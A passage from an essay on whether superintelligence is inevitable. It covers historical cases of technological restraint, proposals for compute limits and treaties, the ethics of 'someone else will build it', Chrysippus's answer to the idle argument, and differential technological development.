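Only nuclear weapons clearly offered a decisive advantage with no equal substitute, and people built them. This supports the argument, but it is one case, and the Americans built the bomb in the middle of a world war because they feared that Germany would build it first. The later history is more awkward. If decisive weapons were irresistible, most countries that could make them should have done so. One can answer that American protection was a substitute for a bomb of one's own. That works for West Germany and Japan, but less well for Sweden, which was neutral and had a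 serious weapons programme before giving it up. (Swedish leaders did have some reason to expect American help in a war.)

The printing press, the machinery and the encryption software all existed before anybody tried to restrict them. These cases, and to some extent the nuclear one, are evidence that useful knowledge is hard to contain once people have it. None of the four shows what happens when governments try to prevent a decisive technology from being built for the first time, because governments have hardly ever tried. The four cases are consistent with the argument mostly because three of them never met its conditions.

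It can also be unclear whether a technology offers an advantage. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that if a machine would probably destroy its makers, they have no more reason to build it than any other useless device. They might still build it by mistake, or because they disagree about the danger, but then they would be misjudging their incentives, and evidence can correct that error.

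### What this means for advanced AI

Maas finds that states have most easily given up technologies that take a long time to develop and earn nothing in the meantime, that a single institution controls, or that the public dislikes. AI, by contrast, earns money at every stage of development, and several companies are developing it. Public opinion is more favourable to restraint. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polls in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

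Limiting superintelligence the way nuclear weapons have been limited would also not be enough. Nine nuclear states are better than twenty-five, but if a single uncontrolled superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, limiting the number of owners would not prevent it. AI Impacts argues that two nuclear reactors carry about twice the risk of one, whereas a single AI system might endanger everyone. People who want to stop superintelligence would have to prevent anyone from building it, and by that standard the effort to restrain nuclear weapons failed in 1945, when the first bomb was built.

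However, AI development is unusually concentrated. *On Inevitability* notes that it would once have been much easier to call the spread of nuclear weapons inevitable, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted them and even a country as poor as North Korea would later manage to build one. Only American and Chinese companies are now near the frontier of AI, and they depend on a few factories for their chips. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Barnett who co-founded Mechanize) argues that this concentration makes restraint possible for now. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes a system in which governments would gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, forbid training runs above a set amount of computation, and inspect each other's compliance. People could keep using existing AI under this system.

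The limit on computation would not work for long by itself, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Estimates of the yearly reduction range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. If a dangerous model took 100,000 chips to train today and this trend continued, a single chip would be enough after about ten and a half years at the lower rate, or less than three at the higher one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would therefore also restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips, while allowing work on applications such as medicine.

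Delay also matters because a trained model is very hard to take back. Peter Barnett points out that a model that needed tens of thousands of chips to train can run on a few. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive, so no government could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy, and inspectors would find models harder to track than plutonium.

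Others have proposed bans of various lengths. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be safe. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes a plan for a treaty to prevent superintelligence for two decades. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. According to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent systems and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. It has not become law. In November Casar prioritised a narrower ban on AI that builds better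 AI.

The American government has shown that it can act quickly against a company. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not require licensing, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. Anthropic's models were available again on 1 July, after 19 days. The government had restricted the use of existing models but had not prevented anyone from training new ones, and in November Anthropic released a model that set a new record.

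International commitments are even weaker. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General asked countries to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks.

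A serious agreement would have to include both the United States and China. The closest precedent, the Baruch Plan of 1946, failed. The American government offered to put atomic energy under international control but would have given up its own bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union refused. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) concludes from this that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead, but also that new technologies can briefly make radical proposals politically possible. An agreement would also need inspections, since the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons on a huge scale after signing a treaty that banned them. Whether the American and Chinese governments would want an agreement depends on how they judge the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* uses game theory to argue that self-interest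 could lead countries to a moratorium. But in September 2025, a month before the Future of Life Institute's statement, the head of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than 53 billion dollars.

### Decades and "some day"

Anyone who said in 1997 that a cloned child was inevitable within 25 years was wrong, because no child had been cloned by 2022. Solar geoengineering is likewise a counterexample to the claim that people always deploy a cheap and feasible technology within fifty years. Superintelligence could still be inevitable within decades, because the incentives to build it are much stronger. But an argument for its inevitability has to rely on facts about AI, since it is not true that every feasible technology arrives within decades.

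The undated claim is much harder to refute, since restraint would have to last for as long as people are able to build the technology. Laplace's rule of succession gives rough odds. Suppose the restraint on human cloning has a constant but unknown chance of failing each year, and has now held for 29 years. The chance that it holds for another 29 is 30/59, or about 51 per cent, and for another 300 it is 30/330, or about 9 per cent. The true figures could be higher if the taboo strengthens, or lower if cloning becomes safe and cheap.

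Restraint sometimes ends because people change their minds about the risk. Grace notes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s until the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about half a million people a year. A treaty that prevented superintelligence for two decades could end the same way. Every prediction of superintelligence before 2046 would have been wrong, but the delay would not be evidence that people could not build it, because hardly anyone would have been trying.

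## What follows for action if a technology will come anyway

The forecast that superintelligence will come some day does not by itself justify the conclusions people draw from it about what to do. Some conclude that restraint is pointless because it can only postpone superintelligence. Others conclude that we should build it as soon as possible, or that an engineer who helps to build it does nothing wrong because somebody else would have taken the job. All of these conclusions need further premises about what is good or about what difference an action makes.

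### From "some day" to "now"

The crudest version of the argument has a single premise.

1. People will build superintelligence some day.
2. Therefore we should build it now.

*On Inevitability* compares this to saying, "I'm going to die someday, so why not today?" Even when an event is unavoidable, its date can matter a great deal. Death is much more certain than superintelligence, and most people still want to postpone it because they value the extra years.

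A better version of the argument explains what we would gain by hurrying.

1. People will build superintelligence some day, whatever we do.
2. The world will be better off once it exists.
3. Building it sooner would not make it much more dangerous.
4. Therefore we should build it as soon as we can.

Barnett and colleagues argue in roughly this way for automating all work. They write that the only real choice is whether to hasten the change or wait for others to start it. Separately, they argue for hastening it because it could produce medical cures that greatly lengthen billions of lives. This is a serious reason, since about 60 million people die every year. If the technology prevented one death in ten, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths.

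The first premise adds nothing to this case. If the second and third are true, we should hurry even if the technology would never arrive without us. We would have more reason to, because our work would then produce the whole benefit instead of bringing it a few years early. Inevitability only rules out never having the machine. That matters to people who think it would be harmful, but if they can only choose when it arrives, they will usually want it later.

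People who disagree about speed mostly disagree about the other two premises. Borretti rejects the second, arguing that people would lose control of superintelligent machines and so would not share in the wealth the machines created. The third depends on very small changes in risk. With about 8.2 billion people alive, if an extra year of safety research lowered the chance of the machine killing everyone by just over 0.07 of a percentage point, it would save about six million lives on average, as many as would be lost because of the delay.

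### "If we don't build it, someone else will"

A builder who withdraws may affect whether the technology ever arrives, when it arrives, who builds it, and how, including what precautions they take. People who say "someone else will build it" deny only that withdrawing affects whether it arrives.

Suppose a machine needs 100 laboratory-years of research, after which a government will build it to a design that everyone has already agreed on. Ten laboratories that publish all their results would finish the research in ten years. If one withdraws and nobody replaces it, the other nine need 11.1 years. The withdrawal delays the machine by about 13 months but doesn't change its design or owner. The delay may not matter. But if a method for controlling the machine will be ready in ten and a half years, the delay means that the method arrives before the machine instead of after it.

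In real cases, it usually also matters who builds the technology. A company may say that it has to stay in the race because its rivals are less careful. Suppose three companies are equally likely to finish first, and the technology has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the careful company builds it and a 20 per cent chance if either of the others does. The overall risk is 15 per cent if the careful company takes part and 20 per cent if it doesn't, so it does some good by staying. But if the extra competition makes all three hurry and adds more than five percentage points to each one's risk, staying does more harm than good. Any company can claim to be the careful one, so outsiders have reason to check that claim.

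A replacement may also be worse than the original, or slow to appear. Drago writes that Meta offered an AI researcher a billion dollars and, when he refused, reportedly added another 500 million. A company would hardly offer that much to someone it could easily replace.

### Does being replaceable excuse anyone?

Knowing exactly how much difference an action makes may not tell us whether it is wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who needs work and could get a job developing chemical weapons. George hates such weapons, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. In another of Williams's examples, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019*, a set of course notes, uses both cases to introduce a puzzle that the philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed. If it makes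 no difference whether we do something, why do we find the decision difficult, and why do we often think doing it would be wrong?

Utilitarians, who judge actions by their consequences, have some reason to accept the excuse that a technology will come anyway. The philosopher Charles Taliaferro (2017) suggests that if nobody can prevent an injury, utilitarians may treat who causes it as an open question. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) applies similar reasoning to jobs. Someone who takes a harmful but well-paid job and gives away much of the salary makes donations that the next applicant probably would not have made, while much of the job's harm would have happened anyway.

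Bernard Williams objected that utilitarians ignore integrity. In his example, George is a chemist offered a job in weapons research that someone else will take if he refuses. Williams argued that George has a special responsibility for what he does himself, and that his convictions are not just one more quantity to weigh. The excuse that someone else will do it anyway would also permit too much. A hired killer may know that someone else will take the contract if he turns it down, but he is still a murderer if he carries it out.

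Glover also considered harms that people do in very small shares. A hundred bandits could each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans, or each could take one bean from every villager. In the second case, no bandit makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concluded that a tiny share of a harm still counts in proportion to its size. If the ten laboratories each employ 1,000 equally useful people, one resignation delays the machine by about nine hours. If the machine will save six million lives a year, that delay means about 6,000 fewer lives saved, which is a strong reason to stay. The delay could matter just as much if the machine is dangerous.

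Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* also explains Glover's idea of a spiral, in which a small act that seems to make no difference does make one by influencing other people. If some supporters of a losing party stop voting, others may give up too. Similarly, an engineer who resigns publicly may encourage colleagues to follow. The notes add that it can be unfair not to do one's part even if doing it would not change the outcome. A laboratory that breaks an agreed pause has let down those who kept it, even if the pause would have collapsed anyway.

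Most people seem to give replaceability some weight when they judge responsibility. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024) propose in *If not me, then who?* that people imagine someone else in a person's place and estimate how likely the outcome would have been to change. The harder the person would have been to replace, the more responsible they seem. This theory describes how people judge, but their judgments could be mistaken.

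Someone who builds a weapon to stay ahead of a more dangerous rival also has to consider how it might be used later. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* points out that defending one's country against an aggressor may justify designing a weapon, but that the design outlasts the emergency and others can use it for unjustifiable harm. One of its examples is Szilard, who worked from 1935 to 1942 to get research done on whether an atomic bomb was possible. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in late 1944, after learning that Germany was not building a bomb. The Americans could finish theirs without him, but he no longer had his original reason for taking part.

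### The idle argument

Others do nothing because they believe the technology is inevitable. Their reasoning is known as the Lazy Argument, or the idle argument. Cicero's *On Fate* applies it to illness.

1. If it is your fate to recover, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor.
2. If it is your fate not to recover, you will not recover whether or not you call a doctor.
3. One or the other is your fate.
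4. Therefore there is no point in calling a doctor.

Chrysippus believed in fate but rejected the argument. He distinguished simple facts from complex ones. He thought it could be a simple fact that Socrates will die on a certain day, whatever Socrates does. But it is a complex fact that Laius will have a son, Oedipus, because Laius cannot have one without sleeping with a woman. Similarly, if Milo is going to wrestle at Olympia, it is wrong to say that he will wrestle whether or not he has an opponent. Chrysippus called such connected events "condestinate". The patient may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because of the doctor.

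Technological achievements are complex facts in this sense. No machine will exist unless people design it, pay for it and build it, so whether humanity gets superintelligence depends on what humanity does. The idle argument is therefore a bad reason for all governments together to do nothing, even if a single engineer can change little. If the argument did work, it would also imply that the builders could stop working.

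Drago compares Mechanize's founders to Marx, who thought revolution was a law of history but wrote a pamphlet to help start one. Marx and the founders could both use Chrysippus's reply as a defence, since revolutions may come about through pamphlets and automation through recruitment. But to use it, they have to admit that the outcome depends on what people do, which gives their opponents a reason to act too.

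The philosopher Carneades was not satisfied with Chrysippus's reply. He argued that if earlier causes necessitate everything, they also necessitate whether the patient calls the doctor, so nothing is in our power. Since he thought some things are in our power, he concluded that not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus's reply does not settle this dispute about free will, but a patient who doesn't know what is fated, and who knows that doctors cure people, has good reason to call one.

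### From "can" to "ought"

The *technological imperative* is the idea that because people can do something, they should do it. Chandler (1995), in *Technological or Media Determinism*, distinguishes the claim that people morally ought to do it from the claims that they must for practical reasons and that they eventually will.

The systems theorist Hasan Ozbekhan gave his 1968 essay *The Triumph of Technology* the subtitle "'Can' Implies 'Ought'". This reverses the ethical principle that "ought" implies "can", which means that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. The reversed version is plainly false as a moral rule, since people can poison a reservoir but have no duty to. Ozbekhan was criticising a way of thinking in which feasibility determines the goal. He recommended *normative planning*, in which people first decide what they value, then ask what is feasible in light of those values,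 and then work out a strategy.

People often credit the physicist Dennis Gabor with the rule that whatever can be made will be made, though it is uncertain whether he put it that way. According to a summary of his book *Inventing the Future*, he held nearly the opposite view, that people are largely free to choose how they shape their environment. By 1970 he thought the most urgent problem for technology was to repair the damage done by earlier technology, according to Today in Science History's *Dennis Gabor Quotes*.

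Gabor also wrote that "the future cannot be predicted, but futures can be invented". In *You can't predict the future by inventing it*, the design researcher Don Norman objects that the most successful inventions change the world in ways nobody could foresee when they were new. This is a problem for Ozbekhan's planners, who may choose a technology for one purpose and get quite different results. It also weakens the technological imperative, because being able to build something is even less of a reason to build it if nobody knows what it will do.

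A new ability sometimes creates a duty. Once doctors have a cheap vaccine, letting children die of the disease is much harder to justify. But the duty depends on the value of the children's lives, and the vaccine only makes it possible to save them.

### How expecting a race can start one

Some predictions come true because people believe them. Merton called these self-fulfilling prophecies, and one of his examples was a bank run, in which depositors expect a sound bank to fail and ruin it by withdrawing their money. Fisher and Severini fear that the belief that AI is inevitable could start a race in the same way.

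This can happen if each competitor would rather hold back, but only if the others do too. The table shows invented payoffs for one company, whose rival faces the same choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company holds back | 4 | 0 |
| Company races | 3 | 2 |

If the company thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, so racing is better if *p* is more than one third. If both companies expect a race, both will race and get 2 each instead of 4, and each will conclude that it was right about the other.

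If we change the 3 to a 5, racing is better whatever the company expects its rival to do, so changing that expectation would not persuade it to pause. Fisher and Severini's argument is therefore strongest if winning the race is worth less than a shared pause, for instance because the winner might lose control of the machine.

*Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (Technology and Society, 2026) argues that warnings about a technology people fear can set off a race to build it. The atomic bomb is a partial example. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written mainly by Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that very powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium. Germany never made a sustained effort to build the bomb. However, the letter at first led only to a small committee, and the American project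 became large only after British scientists reported in 1941 that a bomb was practicable. The fear of Germany was also reasonable given what the Americans knew.

Some researchers have looked for similar beliefs in what AI companies publish. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei. Barkett argues that both make human-level AI seem historically inevitable. Altman writes about "the path to the Intelligence Age", as if the destination existed before anybody chose it. He also reduces a long history of competing ideas and huge investments to the words "deep learning worked".

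The evidence from Amodei's essay is weaker. Barkett relies on a passage about where humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". But the passage is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei thinks AI could help people reach these sooner, and he explicitly avoids calling them inevitable.

Close reading can show how an essay presents a decision as a fact of nature but, as Barkett acknowledges, not whether readers are persuaded. It also can't show whether they then act differently, and two essays are too few to establish how common such language is. To measure the language's effect, researchers could randomly assign readers to versions of an essay with or without it, then compare their support for regulation or willingness to invest.

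Promises about a technology may also help bring it about by attracting money for research. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) defines "deep hype" as promises about a distant and vague future that nobody can check yet, so they attract money for longer than ordinary hype. This account is plausible, but the paper is theoretical and based on statements by people in the industry, so it does not measure how much investment the promises caused. Investors also respond to results, such as the leading companies' fast-growing revenue.

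Belief in inevitability can also influence people who fear the technology. Borretti argues that many AI safety researchers look for ways to make superintelligence go well but never consider preventing it. For example, if machines made human labour worthless, these researchers would propose laws and institutions to protect people, but Borretti thinks no institution could protect people without economic power. Borretti concedes that it is rational to keep looking for a solution if the only alternative is certain death. The researchers should therefore first ask whether prevention is a real alternative.

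### Changing the order

Even if people will eventually gain every important capability, as Bostrom's conjecture predicts, they may be able to choose which ones they gain first. Bostrom recommends *differential technological development*, which means slowing down dangerous technologies, especially those that threaten humanity's survival, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from other dangers. Drago argues that people can develop protective technologies without developing more dangerous ones.

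Suppose a new weapon will arrive in 2030 and a complete defence against it in 2035, and each year between the two carries a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe. The total risk over the five years is about 9.6 per cent. Delaying the weapon or advancing the defence by three years would cut it to about 4 per cent. Getting the defence first would eliminate it, and in every case both technologies would still be built.

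*Differential Technology Development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) recommends advancing three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous, defensive technologies limit the damage it can do, and substitutes provide similar benefits with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. For this to work, people must be able to foresee the effects of different technologies and change their relative timing. Sandbrink and colleagues think both are sometimes possible. The Apollo programme is good evidence that timing can be changed, since a government paid for technologies that Drago thinks might otherwise not have existed for decades.

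It is often harder to know which order is best. Bostrom, for example, asks whether nanotechnology or superintelligence should come first. Suppose nanotechnology has a 5 per cent chance of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 10 per cent chance, but a safe superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology. The total risk is 10 per cent if superintelligence comes first and 14.5 per cent if nanotechnology does. But if nanotechnology came first and safety researchers could use the extra time to reduce the risk from superintelligence to 4 per cent, the total risk would be only 8.8 per cent. Research can also have both good and bad effects. A method that makes AI follow instructions more reliably makes it safer but also more profitable, which may speed up the whole field.

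Drago's hope for AI that keeps human workers competitive also depends on the order in which technologies are developed. He expects strong demand for such tools, because people will pay to stay employable. But he thinks this demand depends on ordinary people still having money to spend, so if machines replace too many workers first, the tools may never become competitive. Societies had a long time between industrialisation and catastrophic climate change to develop renewable energy, and they may have much less time to develop these tools. Drago adds that Mechanize is also trying to change the order, by speeding up full automation before anyone has invented competitive tools for human workers.
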